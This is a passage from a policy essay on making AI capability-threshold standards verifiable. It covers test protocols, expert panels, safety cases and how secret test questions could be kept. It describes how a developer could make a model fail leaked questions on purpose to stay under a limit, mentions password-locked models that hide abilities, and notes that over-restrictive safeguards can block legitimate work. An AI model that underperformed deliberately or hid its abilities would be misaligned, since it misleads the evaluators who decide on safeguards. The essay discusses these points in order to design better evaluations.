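| The Network's guide | Common scoring; separate questions for tuning and final results | Prompts, budget, number of attempts; agent and uplift tests |
| Joint tests of 2024 and 2025 | The models and subjects in each exercise | Any continuing requirement; dangerous capabilities |
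| ISO/IEC 42119-8, in preparation | Concepts, ways of testing and documentation | Quantities such as the number of prompts |

In July, ISO/IEC (2026) published TR 42106, a related document on benchmarking the quality of AI systems. It is a Technical Report, so it cannot contain requirements.

Having a single laboratory run the tests can also reduce disagreement. NIST began a programme of this kind in July 2026. Developers submit models, and NIST scores them on hidden data with common measures, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The programme starts with models that handle images and text, on subjects such as genomics and public safety. Using one laboratory makes comparisons between models fairer, but a systematic mistake by that laboratory would affect every result, with no second laboratory to notice it.

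To find out whether its protocol is reproducible, a committee could organise the missing study. Eight laboratories could each run the same open-weight model 59 times on the same cyber range. At $85 an attempt, the computing would cost about $40,000, plus staff and setup. The Network has ten members, so it might be able to find eight suitable laboratories.

### Comparable scores and determined attackers

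Fixing more settings in a standard should bring two laboratories' results closer together, but those results may then be further from what a determined attacker could achieve. At $85 per 100 million tokens, an attacker with $10,000 could buy nearly 12 billion tokens, more than a hundred times the token budget for one attempt on The Last Ones. The attacker could also change the harness after each failure, which a fixed protocol forbids.

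If a protocol understates what models can do, a committee could compensate by setting the limit below the level it considers dangerous. If the protocol typically understates a model's ability by 20 points, the committee would set a limit of 40% to catch models capable of 60%. But the gap varies. GPT-6 Astra's scores with the two harnesses differed by 37 points, and AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones do. A margin based on this year's models might therefore be too small for next year's. A test budget set in dollars would buy more computing as prices fall, but scores from different years would then no longer come from the same test.

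Combining a fixed test with a freer one is probably better:

*The laboratory shall run test T under protocol P. It shall then spend D working days trying to obtain a higher score by any method, with the safeguards removed, and shall record each method so that another laboratory can repeat it. The higher score shall count.*

The fixed part gives every model the same minimum test. The free part can only raise the score, so a lazy or unlucky team cannot cancel a dangerous result from the fixed part. A second laboratory can check any success in the free part by repeating the recorded method. But when the free part finds nothing, the verdict still depends on the laboratory's skill, and developers would have a reason to choose a laboratory that rarely finds anything.

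Accreditation could limit that incentive. In other industries, organisers test laboratories by sending them samples with known properties to measure. For AI, the sample could be a password-locked model, and a laboratory that failed to recover its hidden ability would not qualify to test real models. Passing would not prove that a laboratory can find every ability, since abilities in real models may be hidden in other ways. But the committee writing the standard could at least replace the phrase "competent tester" with a test result that someone can check.

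## Can expert judgement be made checkable?

Even if every laboratory got the same score from a test, people would still have to decide which danger to test for, how high a score is too high, and what to conclude when tests give conflicting results. At present, the developer's staff decide with help from experts they invite. A standard could specify who makes these judgements, how they make them and what they must record, though it cannot remove the need for judgement.

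### From test scores to a classification

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, shows several of these decisions. To find out whether Astra had reached the High level for biology, OpenAI hypothesised that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices. It then chose four written tests of that skill and used human experts' scores to set a limit for each.

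| Test | Limit | Basis of the limit | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 80th percentile of experts | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 80th percentile of experts | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Most common expert answer to each question | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th percentile of experts | 48.4% | 63.5% |

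OpenAI counts refusals as correct because safety training makes the model decline questions it might be able to answer. On the test of tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by doing, this adds 16 of the 60 questions to Astra's score and takes it over the limit. The choice of limit matters just as much. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 puts the 80th percentile of experts on the same test at 63%. If OpenAI had used the 80th percentile as the limit, as it did for the other tests, Astra would have exceeded it without counting refusals as correct.

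Astra exceeded three of the four limits, and OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High. The card gives no rule for how many limits a model has to exceed. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests in question, because the scores may now be too high to be informative. An outsider can repeat the comparisons in the table, but another expert with the same four scores could reasonably have asked for a laboratory trial before deciding.

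The limits for the Critical level in biology depend even more on opinion. OpenAI set provisional limits for three new tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It acknowledges that setting them was difficult. One test asks the model to predict how well certain coronaviruses enter cells. Its limit is 0.75, and Astra's best score was 0.45. The card does not report how much the experts' answers varied, so readers cannot tell whether most would have accepted a limit of 0.4, which Astra would have exceeded.

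### "Cannot rule out"

Precautionary classification means treating a model as past a threshold because the developer cannot show that the model is below it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

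OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 in August 2025. It placed the model "on the cusp" of the threshold and said the High classification was mainly to prepare the organisation for later updates. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found GPT-5 broadly similar to OpenAI's older model o3. On the Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-5 scored 41.4% and o3 scored 42.0%. OpenAI had not classified o3 as High, so nobody could have derived the different classifications from those results. The decision on GPT-5 was defensible, but it reflected a change in how OpenAI handled doubt.

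The evidence on Astra's cyber abilities came in stages. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, but gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Outsiders could verify almost nothing in the announcement, but if OpenAI had waited for evidence it could publish, the model would have been less protected in the meantime.

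OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, and the system card two days later described the expert-led tests. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. OpenAI's experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The experts supervised but were not allowed to contribute ideas.

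This is strong evidence about two products, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so someone had to judge that these results, together with the benchmarks and outside tests, were representative. Irregular reported successful attacks on other real products, though it had seen no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI withheld the product names and attack details to protect users, so outsiders could not repeat the tests.

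Anthropic calls its threshold for non-novel weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2. In June 2026, it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic later treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached only CB-1 too. The CB-2 decision for Mythos 5.1 depended so much on evaluations run by people that an outsider would need the experts' full assessments to repeat it.

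Anthropic activated stronger safeguards because of doubt about whether Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold, but it did not treat the upper threshold as crossed despite doubt about Mythos 5. It may have had good reasons for the difference, but readers cannot tell from its classifications how much doubt it will accept. Only weeks before the Mythos 5 decision, Anthropic had reworded the upper threshold, which it considered a clarification and not a substantive revision, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

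### Asking experts separately

If a decision depends on expert opinion, a standard can at least specify how to collect it. In an ordinary meeting, the most senior person may speak first and influence everyone else's estimates. Structured expert elicitation is meant to prevent this. RAND developed the best-known method, Delphi, in the 1950s. In Delphi, experts answer separately, receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds.

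A newer method, IDEA, combines private estimates with a discussion. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Applied to uplift, it would work like this:

1. A facilitator gives every expert the same evidence and a precise question, such as how many of 100 novices with the model would complete task T in eight weeks.
2. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible number, a highest plausible number, a best estimate, and their confidence that the true number lies within the range.
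3. The facilitator adjusts all the ranges to the same level of confidence and shows them to the group without names.
4. The experts discuss why they differ, which often reveals that they understood the question differently.
5. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
6. The facilitator combines these answers by a rule fixed in advance. The experts do not have to agree.

For the third step, suppose an expert gives a best estimate of 20 and is 60% confident that the true value lies between 10 and 30. To get a 90% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which gives 5 to 35.

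A standard would have to name the rule for combining the experts' estimates in the last step, because that rule can decide whether a model passes. Suppose five experts estimate that a model multiplies novices' success by 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5 and 6, and the limit is 2. The median is 1.8, so the model passes. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five numbers and takes the fifth root, is 2.2, and the ordinary mean is 2.6, so the model fails under either.

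Calibration questions test the experts themselves. The facilitator asks for 90% ranges on questions whose answers are known, but not to the experts, and counts how often each expert's ranges contain the true answer. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about nine answers in ten, and would contain five or fewer only about once in 600 sets of ten questions. Some methods give more weight to experts who do well. Uplift trials are a good source of such questions, because even the team behind the Active Site trial greatly overestimated how many people would complete the core tasks.

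However, people who are good at predicting the results of laboratory trials may not be good at predicting attacks, and there have been very few attacks to test them on. An assessor can verify that a panel followed the protocol and that its members were well calibrated on the test questions, but not that the panel's answer about a weapon is correct.

### How far do experts agree?

Experts agree very little on the broadest questions about AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 0.38%, and months of discussion did not close the gap.

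A later study by the same institute also found that discussion had little effect. People who were concerned about AI and people who were sceptical spent eight weeks examining their differences. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The organisers had selected people who disagreed, so these figures exaggerate the spread among experts in general.

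A threshold decision concerns a narrower question, such as whether a given model can help with a given laboratory task, and experts may agree more closely on that. SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, has asked experts for narrower estimates of this kind about cyber attacks. In the modelling study by Barrett and colleagues, human experts took part in a Delphi exercise to estimate how the number and success of attacks would change with a model's test scores. The team also used language models as simulated experts, which is much cheaper. But if the simulated experts all come from one model, their estimates may agree because they share its mistakes. Anterola and colleagues propose using IDEA to replace the assumptions in their own cyber calculation.

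For a standard, agreement between separate panels matters more than agreement within one panel. Pistillo quotes a British government recommendation for thresholds on which "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree", which is close to a definition of verifiability.

A committee could test this by giving two panels the same files on a set of models. Raw agreement would be a misleading measure. If each panel finds that 80% of the models have crossed the threshold, two panels that guess at random at that rate will still agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). A common statistic called kappa corrects for this:

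κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the panels agree on 80% of the models, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.375, just over a third of the possible improvement on chance. A committee could require a minimum κ before a panel's finding counts as evidence of conformity.

### What an assessor can check in a safety case

A panel also needs something to judge, such as a safety case, which is an argument backed by evidence. OpenAI now wants one before further training. According to Stelling and colleagues, the argument is typically that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harmful actions. Only the first is about the capability threshold, while the other two are about whether the developer has done enough once a model has crossed it.

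Pistillo proposes that developers commit to producing safety cases at set stages of development and choose safeguards according to the confidence each case supports. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 already has a similar structure. For novel weapons, it describes the threat, the capabilities and use of current models, and the company's safeguards, then assesses the overall risk.

Several features of such a document are open to an objective check:

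| Feature | What a clause could require | What the assessor would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The case addresses every attack route on a published list and reports every test the developer ran. | Whether the list omits a route |
| Competence | The reviewers have stated qualifications and have answered calibration questions. | Whether they are right about this model |
| Independence | The reviewers' payment does not depend on their findings, and they disclose their ties to the developer. | Whether hopes of future work influenced them |
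| Recorded dissent | The case includes every reviewer's written objections and the developer's reply to each. | Whether the objection or the reply is correct |

Some of these practices exist. SecureBio discloses whether a company paid for an assessment, refuses funding that depends on the results, and says publicly when it had too little access to the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what reports on chemical and biological tests should disclose, including how the results inform decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied this standard to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found each contained useful details the others left out.

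Dissent is rarer in published documents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a later Anthropic risk report that includes a review by one of the company's own models. The model had access to internal documents and completed the review in 24 minutes. The review criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic's publication of this criticism sets a useful precedent for openness, but a review by a developer's own model would not meet any reasonable requirement of independence.

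The assessor also needs access to the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this section of the February report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal test suites and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic and tried to mark the conclusions that it influenced. A reader without that access could check METR's reasoning but not all of its premises.

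### Would this only certify paperwork?

A complete, well-reviewed document can still be wrong, and certifying it may give people unwarranted confidence. A British Nimrod surveillance aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. An AI developer that has released several models without a catastrophe could easily make the same assumption.

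But the Nimrod safety case had faults that a competent assessor could have found without knowing about the fire. According to Haddon-Cave, the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. A completeness check should have stopped anyone from signing off the case, though it would not have proved the aircraft safe.

Other kinds of conformity assessment also depend on judgement. ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, covers inspection against specific requirements and, "on the basis of professional judgment", against general ones. It sets conditions on the inspectors' competence and independence. International auditing standards require auditors to document their significant judgements well enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand them. ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers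 to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the level.

Regulating judgement in this way does not make it reliable. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American public companies, estimated that in about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB selects many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, it could find these failures because auditors had to record their work, and a clause requiring judgements to be recorded would allow the same kind of inspection for AI. A bad audit may also come to light when a company collapses, but a wrong judgement about weapons could remain hidden until an attack.

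### Reversing the burden of proof

As with the uplift trial and the cyber range, a clause that relies on expert judgement can resolve doubt against the developer. Compare two clauses:

- *If the evidence shows that the model has crossed the threshold, the developer shall apply safeguards S.*
- *The developer shall apply safeguards S to every model that scores above x on screening test T, unless an independent panel finds, under protocol I, that the model is below the threshold.*

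Under the first clause, the assessor has to decide what the evidence shows. Under the second, the assessor usually only has to check the screening score and the safeguards, and a difficult judgement is needed only when a developer asks for an exemption. If GPT-5 exceeded the screening score, OpenAI would not have needed to explain why it treated the model as High. If the same rule applied at the upper threshold, Anthropic would have had to persuade a panel that Mythos 5 was below CB-2.

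How much doubt should be enough depends on the cost of each error. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, M the cost of missing a dangerous model and F the cost of unnecessary safeguards, then safeguards are worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should apply safeguards whenever the probability that a model has the dangerous capability is above 1%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the figure is 10%. A committee would have to choose this ratio openly, whereas the wording "cannot rule out" leaves the choice to the developer.

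The panel's voting rule has a similar effect. Suppose each of five experts has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model and an 80% chance of correctly clearing a harmless one. If their errors are independent, a majority vote clears 16% of dangerous models and 94% of harmless ones. Requiring a unanimous vote lowers those rates to 0.2% and 33%. In practice, the experts read the same file and would often make the same mistake, so the panel would clear more dangerous models under either rule.

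Users bear some of the harm from false alarms. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. The safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. These restrictions provide protection if Astra is as capable as OpenAI believes, but the same restrictions on a harmless model would keep a useful tool from the people who repair vulnerabilities.

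Safeguards can also make it harder to clear a model later. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which is sensible when a model refuses a few questions, but a harmless model trained to refuse all of them would score 100%. A standard that allows exemptions would therefore have to give the panel access to a version of the model without its safety training.

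## Are threshold details too sensitive to publish in a standard?

Anyone can buy a standard, including a person who wants to build a weapon and a developer who wants its model to fail a test on purpose, so some of the material behind a threshold should stay out of the text. "Threshold details" covers at least five things: the threshold sentence, the reference scenario (the attack that the threshold's writers had in mind), the test tasks, the pass mark and the results for a named model. A committee should decide on each one separately because they differ so much in sensitivity.

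### Dangerous information and unseen tests

People give two reasons for keeping a test secret, and often merge them. One is that the content is dangerous. *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses that term for risks that arise from spreading true information. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a virus. Drawing attention to particular ideas can also be dangerous, because a list of the most promising ones saves an attacker work even if all of them are already public.

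The other reason is that a test stops working once a model has trained on it, which is why Scale withholds the DualChem chemistry questions.

The two reasons for secrecy require keeping information from different people. Dangerous content must be kept from attackers, but the developer can often see it and may need to in order to build safeguards. An unseen test must be kept from the developer above all. The two kinds of information also need to stay secret for different lengths of time.

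| Material | Could it help an attacker? | Must the developer not see it before the test? | When could a laboratory publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on making a weapon | Yes | Yes | Perhaps never |
| A simulated network of an invented company | Very little | Yes | When it retires the test |
| A working attack on a real product, found during a test | Yes | No | After the maker has repaired the flaw |
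| The statistical method and the decision rule | No | No | At once |

Leaked questions can distort a score in either direction. On an ordinary benchmark, a developer wants a high score and could train its model on the answers. On a test with a safety limit, the developer benefits from a low score and could train the model to fail the questions it has seen. Suppose a model can answer 60% of 600 questions and the limit is 50%. If the developer obtains 150 of the questions and trains the model to get them wrong, the model still answers 60% of the other 450. That is 270 correct answers, or 45% of the total, so the model passes. A laboratory could detect this by adding 200 new questions. The model would get about 60% of them right, and the 15-point difference from its score on the original questions would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

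### What each detail gives away

| Detail | What publication could give away | What secrecy costs |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold sentence | Almost nothing | Developers cannot know what their duty is |
| Reference scenario | The agents, targets or routes that experts find most promising | Assessors imagine different attackers and reach different verdicts |
| Test tasks | Parts of a route to harm, and questions to train on | Outsiders cannot find faulty questions |
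| Pass mark | A score to stay just below | Developers cannot plan, and rivals may suspect that the mark moved |
| Results for a named model | Which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking | Customers and other states have to trust the tester |

The threshold sentence can be published, as developers have done with theirs for years. The reference scenario needs more care. A committee can safely state the attacker's training, budget and time, and the scale of harm, but a list of the hardest stages of a biological attack, with estimates of how much a model eases each one, would help attackers plan. Anterola and colleagues want a biological limit to depend on those stages, so the estimates would have to be restricted to the people who apply the limit.

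Test tasks can sometimes be designed to be harmless. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The researchers removed sensitive material and published the rest. That solves the problem of dangerous content, but the test is no longer unseen, and any developer can train on the questions. A score also shows less about whether a model has crossed a threshold the further the task is from real weapons work.

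Keeping the pass mark secret would achieve little. OpenAI published the four biology limits it applied to Astra, and an attacker learns nothing about biology from them. A developer that knows the pass mark but not the questions can stay below it only by making the model less capable, which is no problem, or by hiding the model's ability across the whole subject, which the elicitation methods are meant to detect.

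Results for a named model help both attackers and defenders. Help Net Security reports that successful runs on AISI's Zero Energy network had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A criminal can learn from these figures which model is better and what an attack might cost. But Britain's cyber security agency also warned, on the basis of the same results, that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that ordinary users face, so a criminal would first have to get past those.

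The level of detail in published results matters more than whether they name the model. According to FedScoop, DualChem's main finding is that models answer most questions even when they recognise a possible dangerous use. This is a useful warning to regulators, but a table of which questions each model answered would show anyone who wanted the answers which model to ask. Gray Swan, a private security company, has chosen to publish more. According to its press release, the Frontier Hazard Tracker it launched on 1 December (Gray Swan, 2026) makes evaluations and underlying results public for 17 benchmarks, one of which covers chemical and biological risks. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, although it also works for AI developers.

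### What ISO and IEC rules allow

A standard often relies on other documents. If readers need such a document in order to apply the standard, it is a normative reference, and clause 10.2 of the Directives sets conditions for it. When the document comes from outside ISO and IEC, ISO/IEC require that:

- the committee regards it as widely accepted and authoritative;
- its publisher agrees to the reference;
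- the publisher promises to tell the committee about planned revisions;
- it is available on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms;
- anyone who needs a patented item to apply it can get a licence.

A normative reference also has to be publicly available, meaning any user can obtain it, so an annex restricted to vetted laboratories would not qualify, whatever its price. A committee can list such an annex in the bibliography, but users don't have to follow the documents listed there to comply with the standard.

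The rule probably leaves room for secret questions, because it applies to documents, and a set of questions is arguably closer to a laboratory's apparatus or test samples. A standard can require a load of 100 kg without supplying the weight. The public text would specify how to build a set of questions: the subjects, the difficulty, the number, the checks on the answers and the rules for replacing questions. Each laboratory would then hold a set that meets the specification. The Directives were hardly written with secret questions in mind, so a committee would be wise to settle the point with ISO and IEC before it starts drafting.

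The reference rules also affect how quickly the tests can change. A dated reference fixes one edition of a document, while an undated reference also covers later editions. Clause 10.4 permits an undated reference only to a complete document, and only if the committee can accept all future changes. An undated reference to the specification would let a technical body keep the tests up to date, but the committee would have to accept that body's changes before seeing them.

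Clause 9.4.2 also excludes limiting values "of strictly local importance", so a pass mark that only one country accepts does not belong in an international standard.

### Drafting with rivals in the room

The drafts of a standard might contain dangerous details even if the final text does not. The committee responsible for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has American, British, Chinese and Russian members. Its working drafts go to experts from many countries, and every national body can vote on the enquiry draft. Several national bodies, including Britain's BSI, also invite public comments at that stage. An American delegate who told a committee meeting which weapon a task resembles, or which step a model made easier, would reveal it to every delegation present.

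The committee would therefore have to agree on a specification without seeing the tests that inspired it. Members may suspect that the country with the most secret knowledge is writing rules that suit its own companies. Similar distrust arose in cryptography over Simon and Speck, two encryption methods from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The methods were public, but critics found the NSA's explanation of its design choices incomplete. In 2017, Reuters reported that delegates from several countries, including US allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, feared that the NSA knew how to break them. An ISO/IEC committee abandoned plans to adopt the methods in 2018.

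States could instead write the sensitive part in a smaller group. NATO, for example, has standardisation agreements that it doesn't publish. But a group of allies would leave out China, whose companies produce some of the most capable open-weight models.

### Closed testing in 2026

The United States already tests AI models out of public view. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI (now CAISSI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow government evaluators to test models before release, including in classified environments. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can take part through a task force called TRAINS.

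A classified environment also solves a practical problem with unseen questions. If a laboratory sends its questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can read them in its logs. The laboratory can ask the developer to promise not to look, or it can run the model on its own machines, but then the developer has to hand over the model, its most valuable property. CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March on evaluations that keep data confidential. One known technique is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor where the laboratory loads its questions, the developer loads its model, and only the agreed result comes out.

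Evaluators have published results while keeping test questions private. Scale tested about 30 models on DualChem and announced overall accuracy without releasing the questions. NIST's new evaluation programme takes the same approach, using data that *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) calls exclusive.

Publication also stopped because the Trump administration prevented CAISI from releasing its model assessments starting in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI and UK AISI still published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By 8 November, CAISI had still not resumed publishing its research and had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said that the White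 House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office.

Nobody appears to have claimed that the withheld reports contained dangerous information, and the centre had published similar reports before. Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House could have findings altered or toned down to suit the industry. Others argue that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Outsiders cannot tell whether the secrecy protects the public or the companies, which is a drawback even if the motives are good.

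Foreign evaluators also had trouble getting early access to new models that autumn. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the British institute, AISI, access beforehand. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

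On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the same month that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI has since said that AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. It is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan told reporters that a country that depends on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

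### Public rules with restricted details

Other fields have long made requirements public while keeping some of their details secret. American nuclear power plants must be able to repel the attackers described in a "design basis threat". The public regulation, 10 CFR 73.1, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die and may attack from several directions, have help from an insider and use vehicle bombs. The number of attackers and the size of the bombs are in restricted documents, which plant staff may read if they have a need to know and have passed background checks. At least once every three years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages a mock attack on each plant. It publishes overall results but not the weaknesses it finds.

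This is close to a capability threshold with a secret reference scenario. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had revised the threat. NRC staff had dropped some weapons from their draft after the industry objected. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence, but the GAO found that the timing made it appear that the NRC had considered what the industry could afford to defend against. The known weakness of a secret scenario is that people living near the plants could not have noticed this, although auditors with access could.

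Rival states accept the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) public guidance, which recommends that each state define a design basis threat for its own facilities and leaves the content to that state. Russia, China and the United States can all follow this guidance without showing one another the threats they define. But this also means nobody can compare how demanding those threats are.

Common Criteria is a closer model for a standards committee because it is itself a standard, ISO/IEC 15408. Accredited laboratories use it to evaluate the security of products such as smart cards. The accompanying method rates the difficulty of an attack with points for time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment. For example, an attack might take an expert (6 points) up to a month (4), with restricted design information (3), easy access to the product (1) and specialised equipment (4). The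 total of 18 falls in the "moderate" band of 14 to 19. Readers learn how strong an attacker the product withstands without learning how the attack works. An AI committee could describe its reference attacker in a similar way.

For smart cards, European certification bodies publish the scoring rules but share a companion document on attack methods only with approved laboratories and selected companies. They publish the certificate and a summary report but keep the detailed evaluation report confidential. About 30 countries, not including China and Russia, recognise certificates under a common arrangement, but recognition above a fairly low level of scrutiny requires further agreements.

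Certified products can still have serious flaws. In 2017, researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced that certified Infineon chips had been generating weak encryption keys for years. The flaw, known as ROCA, affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Infineon had kept its key-generation method secret, and the certification laboratories had missed the flaw. The outside researchers found it by studying the keys the chips produced. Closed testing therefore needs outsiders who can examine the product.

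Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' orders for dangerous sequences. The American guidance that sets out this duty is public, but details of how to get past the screening would help an attacker. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which researchers used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins into more than 70,000 variants, many of which screening software missed. The software's makers had time to improve it before the paper appeared in *Science*. Anyone can read the overall results, but researchers who want the sequences and code must apply to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation. It checks who they are and why they need the material, with stricter checks for more dangerous files. This arrangement suits AI tests better than either publishing everything or keeping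 it all secret, because outside scientists can apply to see the evidence.

### A public clause and a restricted test

Put together, these precedents suggest a clause like this:

*A laboratory accredited under scheme R shall test the model, with its safeguards removed, on a set of tasks that meets specification Q and that the developer has not seen. If the score exceeds x%, the developer shall apply safeguards S. The laboratory shall publish the model version, the protocol, the number of attempts and whether the score exceeded x%.*

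The threshold clause can satisfy the verifiability rule in Clause 5.5, which requires an objective check but does not require that every member of the public be able to carry it out. A second accredited laboratory with the same tasks can repeat the test. If only one body has the tasks, no one else can check its verdict, so the scheme needs at least two bodies that have them.

Publishing only a verdict also helps keep the questions secret. A developer that sees exact scores could learn what is in the test by weakening its model in one narrow subject, resubmitting it and seeing how far the score falls. A pass or fail reveals much less, provided that the scheme also limits resubmissions. The laboratory could publish the exact scores when it retires the questions.

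Faulty questions, like those in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, are a more serious problem. In a secret set, they could go unnoticed and affect verdicts for years. The second laboratory should therefore audit the answers, and both should release harmless tasks after retiring them. Before each test, the laboratory could publish a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short code that changes if the file does. An inspector could later use it to confirm that the laboratory had not swapped in easier questions.

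An official can still suppress a verdict. If CAISSI had been the only approved tester in June 2026, a stop on publication could have left developers unable to show that they conformed. The laboratory should therefore have a duty to publish by a deadline, without needing a minister's permission. A standard cannot force a government to respect that duty, but interference in one country would do less damage to a scheme with laboratories in several. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". People would need that kind of faith to accept a bare verdict from a single government office.

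Attackers can learn which model to target from a verdict that it is above the limit, so the laboratory could wait to report the verdict until the safeguards are in place. With an open-weight model, it would have to report before the release.

The design works least well between rivals. A Chinese developer is unlikely to send an unreleased model to an American laboratory, and neither government would share its weapons questions. Each country could keep its own question set under the common specification, as IAEA members do with their threat descriptions. Unlike those descriptions, the two sets could be compared if both laboratories tested the same ten open-weight models and exchanged only the total scores. If models that score 50% on the American set typically score 60% on the Chinese one, a 50% limit in the United States corresponds to a 60% limit in China. If one country quietly made its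 questions easier or harder, its scores would shift, and the other could ask why.

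## What do laws, codes and standards projects require at present?

The laws and codes that apply to advanced AI models contain many numbers, most of which determine which companies have duties. Almost none limits a dangerous capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. SB 53 places its main duties on developers with revenues above $500 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A company with these duties sets most of its capability thresholds itself.

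### Europe's measurable tiers

The most detailed public text is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models, although following it is not conclusive evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The Code's commitments are worded with "will", where an ISO standard would use "shall".

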